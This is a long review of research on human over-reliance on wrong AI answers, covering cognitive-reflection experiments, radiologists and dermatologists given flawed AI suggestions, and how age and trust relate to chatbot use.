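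The abstract on Shaw's university page (The Wharton School, *Steven Shaw*) links greater surrender to higher trust, lower need for cognition and lower fluid intelligence. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article for managers, goes further, describing people who enjoy thinking and reason well as "better protected" and more likely to notice a faulty answer and push back. The separate experiments support this less well, especially for need for cognition. The next table gives odds ratios for a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait.

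| Trait | Opened the chatbot, Study 1 | Followed its wrong answers, Study 1 | Followed its answers, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 2.51 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (not significant) | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not quite significant) | 0.23 | 1.09 (not significant) |

In Study 1, people who enjoyed thinking did better when the chatbot was wrong, apparently because they opened it less often. Once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, reported that people high in need for cognition "recognized and rejected" wrong outputs more often. Study 1 found no clear evidence that they were better at rejecting them, but it didn't rule this out. People consulted the chatbot on only about 440 of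 the problems where it was wrong, and the confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 1.51, which is consistent with considerable protection or none.

Consulting the chatbot less protects people from its wrong answers, but they also lose the benefit of its right ones. Someone who never opened it would look perfectly resistant on the pooled measure, because their accuracy wouldn't depend on whether the chatbot was right. In Study 2, the 170 people who opened it at most once were about as accurate when it would have been wrong as when it would have been right.

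In Study 1, fluid intelligence strongly predicted rejecting wrong answers once people had seen them, but in Study 2 it predicted neither opening the chatbot nor following its answers. These results may still be consistent, because the Study 2 analysis appears to count right and wrong answers together. If people with higher fluid intelligence followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, the two differences could cancel out. An effect of trust would still show up, because people who trust AI follow more of both.

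People in Study 2 who opened the chatbot at least twice scored a little lower on need for cognition than those who rarely opened it (3.36 against 3.57). Their fluid intelligence scores were almost identical, at 6.12 and 6.16 out of 13. The statistical test for the need for cognition difference seems to have counted each person once per problem instead of once overall, which would make the difference look more certain than it is. In a separate analysis by Shaw and Nave, need for cognition did not significantly predict chatbot use (p = 0.10).

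Earlier research on corrections to false stories suggested that need for cognition adds little once ability is held constant. These experiments are some evidence that it does add something when people can choose whether to ask an AI. The traits in Study 1 correlated with each other at no more than 0.19 in either direction, so need for cognition can't simply have been a proxy for the fluid intelligence score. But a two-minute test is a crude measure of ability, and a better one might have explained more of the link.

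Study 1 also measured one aspect of decision style, need for closure (how much a person wants definite answers and dislikes ambiguity). People high in it were no more likely to open the chatbot, but those who did were more likely to adopt its answers, with an odds ratio of 2.11. The result was only just significant (p = 0.036), and need for closure had no clear effect on accuracy. Shaw and Nave measured no aspect of decision style in the later experiments, so they could not check whether the result replicated.

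### Resistance, or just knowing the answer?

Someone who can solve the bat-and-ball problem can reject a chatbot's answer of "ten cents" without being especially wary of AI, because they can see that it differs from their own. Suppose two people each keep any answer they have worked out and take the chatbot's for the rest. One can solve six of the seven problems and the other can solve two. Both score seven if the chatbot is always right, but if it is always wrong, the first scores six and the second scores two. The first person appears far more resistant to wrong answers, although both treat the chatbot the same way.

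To distinguish resisting a wrong answer from knowing the right one, researchers would have to compare people who solve such problems equally well without a chatbot. This comparison isn't possible in Study 1, because the people who had the chatbot never worked without it. In the later experiments, each person solved only one problem without it, which is too few to estimate anyone's ability. So the link with fluid intelligence may only mean that people who are good at reasoning problems get more of them right, including when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer.

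One of Shaw and Nave's measures makes this problem worse. When people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, 73.2% of responses followed the wrong answer, 19.7% rejected it and were correct, and 7.1% rejected it but made a different mistake. To compare surrender with offloading, the researchers count only the correct rejections as offloading. On this comparison, higher need for cognition (odds ratio 0.46) and fluid intelligence (0.37) strongly predict less surrender. But someone who distrusts the chatbot and then fails to solve the problem isn't counted as offloading, so the comparison partly measures who can solve the problem.

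The chatbot's wrong answers were also always the ones that intuition suggests, so they matched the mistakes people tend to make themselves. A person whose first thought was ten cents would take the chatbot's reply as confirmation. If it had answered 37 cents, even an unreflective reader might have noticed something wrong. The experiments therefore tested people on errors that are unusually hard to catch without careful thought, but that careful thought is enough to catch. Many errors in everyday AI answers, such as a wrong date or a plausible but invented court case, can't be caught by reasoning from the question alone.

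Shaw and Nave also measured the traits after the task. Someone who has just let a chatbot solve half their problems may describe themselves as less fond of thinking. The task is even more likely to affect answers about trust, since a person who caught several errors would have good reason to report less of it. The fluid intelligence test depends less on how people see themselves, but it still depends on effort. A participant who wanted to finish quickly could copy the chatbot's answers and then rush through the test, which would link low scores to surrender even if ability made no difference.

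Analytic people may still be resistant to wrong AI answers. They end up with fewer wrong answers on reasoning problems, which is what matters for many purposes. But it is unclear whether they would have the same advantage on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

There is much less evidence on whether a person's CRT score predicts resistance to wrong AI answers. Shaw and Nave used CRT problems as the task, so they could not sensibly also use them to measure participants' analytic thinking. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) gave participants a four-problem version with less arithmetic, to see whether analytic thinking affects belief in AI predictions about a person's own behaviour. But believing a personal prediction is quite different from accepting a wrong answer to a factual question. CRT scores are strongly linked to how well people judge headlines, but a similar link for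 AI answers has not been tested as thoroughly.

### Loan decisions and other tasks

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, found no sign that people who enjoy thinking made better decisions with AI. The 288 participants completed a questionnaire on this trait, called need for cognition, before the task, so the task could not have influenced their answers. Each then decided whether to approve eight loan applications, described by eleven details such as income and credit history. One group had no AI. The others always saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its stated accuracy of 83%, and most also saw an explanation. The AI was right on five of the eight applications.

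People above and below the middle score on need for cognition were about equally accurate. The odds ratio was 1.03, and its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 1.25, so a difference of more than five or six percentage points is unlikely. Because splitting people at the middle discards information, Cau and Spano repeated the analysis with the full range of scores and again found no relationship with accuracy.

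However, Cau and Spano compared accuracy over all eight applications and did not test separately whether need for cognition mattered when the AI was wrong. Someone who rejects one more wrong recommendation and one more right one ends up with the same score. The study is therefore good evidence that enjoying thinking didn't improve loan decisions overall, but weaker evidence that it had no effect on over-reliance. People high and low in need for cognition both ranked the applicant's details first, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. Cau and Spano had expected the low group to give the AI's recommendation more weight than its explanation.

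*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) addresses the question more directly. It combines data from the loan study with data from a similar one on job applicants. Here Cau and Spano looked only at decisions where the AI was wrong and reported low confidence. Need for cognition had no clear effect of its own, but it did seem to change how explanations worked. Some participants saw which details of the application had influenced the AI's recommendation, while others saw a description of the AI's general rules. Cau and Spano report that people low in need for cognition copied about 11% of the wrong recommendations with the first kind of explanation and 28% with the second. People high in need for cognition showed the reverse pattern, copying about 24% with the first kind and 17% with the second.

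One possible reason is that people who enjoy thinking study the details more closely and find a plausible argument for the AI's mistake. But the result rests on only 133 decisions spread over four groups, and it is barely significant (p = 0.041), so it could have disappeared if a few people had decided differently. The idea is worth testing again, but the evidence doesn't yet justify showing different people different explanations.

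Other research is mixed. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI*, Cau and Spano describe a 2021 nutrition study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people high in need for cognition generally did better. They also list studies on identifying art periods and recommending exercise in which the trait did not consistently predict how people used AI. When they first analysed the job-applicant study as a whole, they found no difference in accuracy or over-reliance. In a maze-solving study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, need for cognition didn't change how explanations affected over-reliance when the mazes were hard.

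### Why the studies disagree

Careful thinking is more likely to expose a wrong AI answer on a CRT problem than on a loan application. A CRT problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a person who tries hard enough has a fair chance of proving the chatbot wrong. In the loan task, even all eleven details leave it uncertain whether the applicant eventually repaid, and most participants had little experience of such decisions. They could think for a long time without finding anything that revealed the AI's mistake. Cau and Spano similarly suggest that need for cognition loses its predictive power as tasks become more complex. But complexity may matter less than whether effort can expose the error, since a patient person can check even a long, complex calculation.

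The studies also differed in whether participants chose to see the AI's advice. Participants in the loan study who had AI advice saw it automatically, while those in Shaw and Nave's experiments had to decide whether to ask for it. In an interview with Dolan, Shaw argued that an experiment that simply presents an AI's answer is no substitute for one where people have a live chatbot and may use or ignore it. If people who enjoy thinking differ from others mainly in how often they ask, a study that always displays the answer can't detect that difference. Study 1 fits this explanation, because the trait predicted whether people opened the chatbot but didn't reliably predict what they did afterwards.

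Cau and Spano drew a related conclusion from earlier work, that need for cognition seemed to matter mostly when people had to request an explanation or give their own answer first. In one music-recommendation study, people had to request explanations, and the explanations raised confidence among those low in need for cognition and lowered it among those high in it. A follow-up study always showed the explanations and found no effect of the trait on how people perceived them. But people also had to request explanations in the job-applicant study, and need for cognition still made no difference. Choosing whether to see an explanation may matter less than choosing whether to see the answer. None of the experiments considered here randomly assigned people to an optional or an always-visible AI answer and compared the effect of need for cognition in the two groups.

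Sample size probably explains some of the disagreement. Shaw and Nave needed 9,593 trials to find an effect of need for cognition that was only just significant. Cau and Spano planned their loan study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed one that small, particularly as only three of the eight recommendations were wrong. Even if the effect is real, it may predict little about any one person. A one-standard-deviation increase in need for cognition in Study 1 raised the odds of rejecting a wrong answer by about a third, if at all, while incentives and feedback in Study 3 raised them more than fourfold.

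## Does knowing the subject protect people from wrong AI answers?

People can catch a chatbot's mistake on the bat-and-ball problem by thinking carefully, but someone who has never learned what a tumour looks like can study a mammogram for an hour without finding a reason to doubt an AI's wrong reading. On questions like this, domain expertise (tested or professional knowledge of the subject) should protect people more than a liking for effortful thought.

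Expertise could help or hurt people's judgment of AI answers. Experts often have an answer in mind before they see the AI's, so they notice when the two differ, and they can judge whether the AI's reasons make sense. But people who have done a task thousands of times may check less, or may discount other people's advice, even when it's good. So the right answers that experts reject matter as much as the wrong ones they reject. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare students, general doctors and specialists.

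### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system that the researchers had in fact simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

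*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared specialists with other doctors. The researchers showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a diagnosis suggested by human experts, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some participants were told the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. This made no significant difference to either group's accuracy, so the table combines the results for both supposed sources.

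| Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |
| Gaube and colleagues, internal and emergency medicine | about 75% | about 38% | 38 points |
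| Gaube and colleagues, radiologists | about 90% | about 50% | 40 points |

(The rounded figures are worked out from the shares of doctors who got both wrong-advice cases right or both wrong.)

In the mammogram study, experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but it more than doubled accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. Still, the most experienced group misrated over half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* that it was surprising to see highly experienced radiologists affected at all. The exact figures probably don't apply to clinics. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites the simulated system and the high error rate as reasons for caution.

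In the X-ray study, radiologists were much better than other doctors at telling good advice from bad, even though wrong advice lowered both groups' scores by about the same number of points. The difference column is therefore a poor guide to who judges advice better. Radiologists accepted about 90% of the right diagnoses and 50% of the wrong ones, a d′ (discrimination ability) of about 1.3. The other doctors accepted 75% and 62%, a d′ of about 0.4. The two groups had a similar tendency to accept advice overall, so the radiologists judged it better without being more suspicious, which is how real protection should work. On a seven-point scale, radiologists also rated wrong advice a full point lower than right advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 lower.

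Everyone in both studies always had advice, so we can't tell how many of the errors the advice caused and how many the doctors would have made anyway. The CRT experiments had the same problem, but it matters less here because knowing the right answer is the main way expertise is supposed to protect people, rather than a rival explanation.

Two smaller studies found larger differences. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some with an AI marking an aneurysm that wasn't there. The share of these scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% without the AI to 23% with it. For very experienced readers it was 63% both times, though that figure came from just 30 readings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study of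 trainee radiologists, found that misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancers but didn't reduce the accuracy of trainees who had finished a rotation in breast imaging. The early-stage trainees also lacked basic skill, choosing the correct BI-RADS category for only 44% of cancers even when the AI was right.

### Does experience predict the effect of AI?

The largest study of this question found no benefit from experience. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, such as a fracture or fluid around the lungs, sometimes alone and sometimes after seeing an AI's estimates. The AI's effect varied considerably, making some radiologists more accurate and others less.

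Yu and colleagues then tried to predict who would benefit from the AI, using years of experience (split at the median of six), specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. None of the three predicted the effect, separately or together. When the three were combined, radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points on a 100-point error scale, and those predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09. Skill didn't predict the effect either, although radiologists who were better without the AI were still better with it.

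This is good evidence that experience doesn't determine how much a radiologist gains from AI overall, but weaker evidence about over-reliance, because the AI was usually close to the truth. Its estimate was within 20 points in about 176,000 judgements and more than 80 points off in only 371. In those 371, radiologists' own error grew by an average of 17 points. Even if experienced radiologists had resisted these rare errors much better than newcomers, the overall averages would barely have changed. Yu and colleagues tested whether experience predicted the average effect of AI, but not whether it predicted resistance to large errors.

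Yu and colleagues also found a statistical problem that affects other research on this question. If a radiologist does unusually badly when working alone, their next set of readings will probably be better with or without an AI, so the AI will seem to have helped a weak radiologist. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, weak radiologists seemed to gain much more from the AI. When they measured the two on separate cases, the pattern was no longer statistically significant.

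There is reason to be careful with reports that AI helps beginners most. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a 2025 review, found several studies in which less experienced readers benefited more, but many had only one reader at a given level of experience. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using an AI, and those who started out weakest improved most. Part of that improvement might have happened without the AI, because people who do unusually badly at first tend to do better on a second try. A more reliable result is that the 65 students who became more accurate and the 26 who became less accurate both reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They knew the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether their answers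 had improved.

### Doctors and wrong answers from language models

A language model can give doctors reasons for a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself, and newer trials test whether bad reasoning misleads them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

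Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points averaged over all six cases, so if the errors did no harm on the three clean cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A medical degree and a course on AI therefore don't make someone safe from wrong answers, but everyone in the trial had both, so it can't show whether either helped.

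In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested doctors in their own field. The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI's wrong answers were errors it had actually made.

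In 48 cases, a doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these cases (65%) and switched in 17. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain the switches, because these doctors had already picked the correct option. Switching was much more common when doctors thought at least one cited passage supported the AI (15 of 23 cases) than when they saw no support (2 of 25).

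Chanda and colleagues conclude that citations can make a wrong answer look well founded, since a cited passage may be about the right disease without proving the point. But the numbers are small, and the doctors judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have read the passages more generously. Even so, experts don't simply check an AI's reasons against what they know, because reasons that look good enough can also make them doubt that knowledge.

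### Are doctors more resistant than the public?

Xu, Hu and colleagues compared doctors with laypeople in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title. The 623 laypeople judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the twelve images each person saw. Some people saw only its verdict and confidence, while others also saw an explanation by a language model. With the explanation, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Without it, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6.

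A second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the disease themselves from a photograph. Wrong AI suggestions changed their accuracy by no more than about two points. Zewe writes in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians "caught AI errors".

The evidence that knowing the subject protects people from wrong AI answers is weaker than it looks, because the doctors had much less accuracy to lose than the laypeople. Working alone, the doctors put the correct disease first only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 percentage points, even if they copied every wrong suggestion. The laypeople started at about 70% on a question with two possible answers. Accuracy also misses some of the doctors' over-reliance. If a doctor replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis,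 the agreement measure counts it as over-reliance, but accuracy stays the same.

Because the two tasks weren't comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They then counted the people who answered incorrectly on every image the AI got wrong. After adjustment, the share was about seven percentage points higher among the students than among the doctors, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 13. This fairer comparison favours experience, but modestly. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* goes too far in stating that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Students and doctors differ in age and knowledge as well as practice, and comparing two groups can't show how protection grows with each year of experience.

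The doctors' resistance also depended on whether they saw the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis. When the AI's answer and a language model's explanation came first, the share of doctors who got every such image wrong was 19 percentage points higher than when the doctors answered first. Studies in which doctors answer first, like that of Chanda and colleagues, may therefore overstate doctors' resistance in clinics where the AI's reading is already on the screen.

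Laypeople who deferred completely to the AI had also been less accurate at the start (65.8% against 72.5% for the others), a gap of less than one image in twelve. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. They may be right, but some of the difference comes from how they defined deference. They counted people as deferring completely if they ended up wrong on both images that the AI got wrong, and someone who found those two images hard would be more likely to start and finish wrong whatever the AI said.

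Beginners may also be less likely to doubt their wrong answers. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' accuracy, correct ones didn't significantly improve it, and the students were no less confident when they were wrong. The practising doctors in Gaube and colleagues' study, specialists or not, were less confident in their wrong diagnoses, which gave them a reason to look again.

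### When experts reject good advice

Professionals can resist wrong AI answers simply by not changing their minds. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (November 2026) compares dermatology professionals with non-experts who worked on an art task. When participants were right and the AI was wrong, the professionals kept their own answer 85% of the time and the non-experts 67%. But when participants were wrong and the AI was right, the professionals took its answer only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. The professionals changed their minds less in both situations, so there is no sign that they were better at recognising when the AI was wrong. The two groups also did different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

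The dermatology doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study were much more selective. When their own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time. They still lost more by refusing good advice than by accepting bad advice. They started with a wrong answer and didn't adopt the AI's right one 61 times, but switched away from a right answer only 17 times. The doctors scored 70.8% alone and 82.6% with the AI. If they had accepted every answer it gave, they would have scored about 87%.

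*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier research with similar findings. Experienced radiologists who dismissed an AI's advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis, and professional forecasters who discounted an algorithm became less accurate. But experts' stated opinions of AI advice are a poor guide to whether they follow it. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague, but they followed it just as often.

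There is less evidence that experts check less because the work has become routine, since none of these experiments was designed to measure that. Time pressure would have a similar effect and is common in professional work. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled against someone who never responded. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each case. About a third contained errors that should have been corrected before the ruling, and 4% should have been rejected outright. No AI was involved, but staff this short of time could easily miss an AI's mistakes too.

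### Lawyers and programmers

Evidence from other professions is thin. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that recommends whether a case meets each legal requirement and cites the passages it relied on. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than those who didn't. This is encouraging for legal work, but the researchers didn't plant errors in its recommendations, and law students aren't yet experts. Of the earlier legal experiments they review, only one involved practising lawyers. It had four participants and didn't measure how AI changed their accuracy.

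Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, measured how closely 173 programmers' solutions matched code that an AI had suggested. Whether the code came with explanatory comments affected how much of it programmers kept, regardless of their expertise. This suggests that presentation can sway skilled programmers as well as beginners, but the study didn't test deliberately wrong code, so it doesn't measure over-reliance. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research showing that both novices and experts have difficulty finding errors in AI-written code.

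### Feeling like an expert

Many studies ask people how much they know about a subject instead of testing them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for example, asked participants how much they had studied physics, logic, probability, ethics and public policy, on a scale from "none" to "advanced". Someone can honestly report taking a college course and remember almost nothing from it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* goes further and uses "experts" to mean people who consider themselves experts, with or without credentials.

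*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied reliance on AI through the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are poor at a task to overrate how well they do it. People who overestimated their own performance tended to under-rely on the AI, keeping their own answers when they would have done better to take its advice.

People who rarely accept AI answers also rarely accept wrong ones. If researchers rely on people's ratings of their own knowledge and count only how often they accept wrong answers, the researchers could therefore credit knowledge with an effect that comes from overconfidence. To avoid this, they need to test people's knowledge and record responses to right answers as well as wrong ones.

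### Outside the expert's own field, and the trouble with job titles

Doctors do worse outside their specialty. The internal and emergency doctors who read X-rays accepted 62% of the wrong advice, compared with 50% for radiologists, and were much worse at telling wrong advice from right. The primary care doctors who looked at skin diseases knew so little about them that their apparent resistance to wrong advice can't be trusted. Neither study shows that expertise gives people a general habit of catching AI errors. None of the experiments described here tested this directly by giving the same professionals wrong answers both inside and outside their field. Until one does, it seems safest to treat professionals outside their field, such as a cardiologist with a tax question, as laypeople.

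Within a field, expertise partially protects people from wrong AI answers. In the clearest comparisons, specialists or very experienced readers accepted wrong suggestions perhaps 10 to 25 percentage points less often than less expert colleagues, but they still made errors in about half of the cases where the AI gave bad advice.

This makes job title a weak basis for deciding who needs protection. In Gaube and colleagues' study, 53 of the internal and emergency medicine doctors and 38 of the radiologists made errors on both cases that came with wrong advice. A hospital that gave extra safeguards only to the non-radiologists would have missed 42% of the doctors who made both errors. It would also have given safeguards to the 17% of non-radiologists who rejected all of the wrong advice they received.

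Gaube and colleagues found that more experienced radiologists were more accurate overall, but neither years of practice nor anything else they measured predicted who would follow wrong advice. Their test couldn't settle the question, because each radiologist received only two wrong suggestions, which makes it almost impossible to tell a susceptible doctor from an unlucky one. 28% of the radiologists missed both, close to the 25% expected by chance if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of catching each one.

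People who have practised the specific task seem to resist wrong AI answers better than beginners do. The trainees who withstood misleading estimates had finished a rotation in breast imaging, which is a more specific measure of experience than a job title or number of years. For qualified professionals, Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each person responds to the AI on realistic cases before deciding who should use it.

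## Are older people, or people less at ease with numbers, more likely to accept wrong AI answers?

Very few studies have given people of different ages the same wrong AI answers to test whether older people are more likely to accept them. There is far more evidence on how much each age group uses AI and how much it says it trusts AI. Neither is the same as over-reliance, since someone who uses a chatbot every day may still check its answers carefully. Older people did better than younger people with false headlines, but the same may not be true of wrong AI answers.

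### Older people see fewer AI answers

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The percentages below are shares of all adults in each age group, including those who never use a chatbot.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots at all | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use chatbots daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Use chatbots for medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
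| Read AI summaries above search results | 72% | 68% | 59% | 38% |
| Have heard a lot about chatbots | 66% | 52% | 35% | 20% |
| Feel extremely or very confident using chatbots | 31% | 23% | 12% | 6% |

Chatbot use among people aged 65 and over has roughly doubled from 12% in 2024, but they are still about a third as likely as people under 30 to use one. This limits how many wrong answers they can accept. Suppose every daily user gets one wrong answer a week. Every 100 people under 30 would then get 31 wrong answers a week, and every 100 people aged 65 and over would get seven. If the younger group accepted 23% of theirs, the older group would have to accept all seven to make as many errors.

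That comparison matters for the total harm in each age group, but not for a person who is already looking at an AI's answer. Older chatbot users also show no sign of avoiding risky subjects. Dividing the medical-advice row by the first row shows that about 48% of chatbot users aged 65 and over use them for medical advice, against about 41% of those under 30. The survey reached few older users, so this difference may be due to chance.

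Search engines also show AI answers to people who never open a chatbot. More people aged 65 and over read AI search summaries (38%) than use chatbots (23%), and another 14% aren't sure whether they read the summaries. Distrust of AI protects people only if they know an AI wrote what they are reading. The National Poll on Healthy Aging's *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI* reports that 92% of Americans aged 50 and over polled in February 2025 wanted to know whether their information came from a person or an AI.

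### Who distrusts AI most depends on the question

Many older Americans distrust AI-generated information. In the February 2025 poll, 46% had very little or no trust in it. In a 2024 poll of 3,379 people aged 50 to 101, 74% had little or no trust in AI-generated health information, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information*. The questions differ, so the lower figure doesn't mean that trust grew. Neither poll included anyone under 50, so they can't show whether older people distrust AI more than younger people do.

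Research that includes younger people has produced conflicting results. *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a survey of 1,044 people in Poland, found that trust in AI fell with age, from an average of 4.21 out of 5 among people aged 25 to 34 to 1.76 among those aged 65 and over. Among people who had used AI for health questions, the correlation between age and trust was −0.76, which is unusually strong for an attitude. The researchers recruited through social media, so the sample may exaggerate the pattern. People who used AI more and had better digital skills also trusted it more, so experience, rather than age itself, may explain some of the difference.

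*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found no significant difference in trust between 56 younger and 74 older adults, although 84% of the younger group and only 12% of the older group had used a language model.

The youngest adults were the most distrustful in the largest experiment. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) showed 1,485 Americans aged 18 to 77 what looked like a language model answering 20 questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. One question was whether it is safe to take Topamax with Tylenol. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, then rated the system as a whole. The odds ratios below compare each generation with the average of all four.

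| Generation | Higher trust in the system | Higher accuracy ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (18–26) | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Millennials (27–42) | not significant | 1.38 |
| Gen X (43–57) | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Baby Boomers (58–77) | not significant | 0.80 |

The youngest and oldest adults doubted the answers more than those in between. A study that compared only students with pensioners could have missed this pattern, and one that fitted a straight line across all ages would have found very little effect of age. The differences remained after Cohn and colleagues controlled for education, race and gender. They did not measure experience with technology, so they couldn't check whether it explained the differences.

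Studies probably disagree partly because they ask about different things. "AI" in a survey can mean anything from a chatbot to the future of work, while participants in this experiment rated a system they had just watched answer ordinary questions. Young Americans use chatbots the most but are also the most pessimistic about AI's effects. In the Pew survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. The samples also differ, since everyone in the experiment had used voice technology before, which probably left out many of the older people least comfortable with computers.

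### Do older people accept more wrong answers?

All the answers in Cohn and colleagues' experiment were accurate, so the doubts of the youngest and oldest adults were misplaced. If they had acted on those doubts, they would have under-relied on the system. The same doubts might have helped them reject wrong answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

Participants also said whether they would check each answer with another source. Overall, age made no difference, but the results varied by topic. Older people were more likely to say they would check answers about medication (odds ratio 1.40 for each standard deviation of age) and health (1.15), and less likely to say so for cooking (0.76), travel (0.89) and careers (0.91).

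This looks like a sensible way to divide effort, because a wrong dose does more damage than a wrong oven temperature. Cohn and colleagues suggest that people over 60 are more likely to have an illness and take several medicines, so errors on these subjects are riskier for them. But their analysis already controlled for how risky people rated each answer, so personal risk can explain the result only if those ratings missed part of it. People may also intend to check far more often than they do.

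Experiments that measure behaviour suggest that older people follow AI advice no more than younger people, and perhaps less. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, participants made a decision and could change it after seeing an AI's advice. The likelihood of relying on the advice fell by 0.36 percentage points for each year of age, or about 11 points between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old. Because this figure covers both good and bad advice, older participants may have been better at spotting bad advice, or they may have changed their minds less often whatever the advice.

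Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found no link between age and the weight people gave to an algorithm's estimate (correlation −0.05). But the median age in that experiment was 28, so it provides little evidence about older people. Only about 100 people received the algorithm's advice, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.14.

Cohn and colleagues describe an earlier study that hints that older people adjust their trust less when a system makes mistakes. People aged 18 to 51 and 65 to 87 rated their trust in self-driving cars in different scenarios. Both groups trusted reliable cars more, but the younger group lowered its trust further after a failure. If older people respond to chatbots in the same way, they might start out warier but learn less from seeing an error. However, the study measured stated trust in cars, so it is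 only weak evidence about who accepts wrong AI answers.

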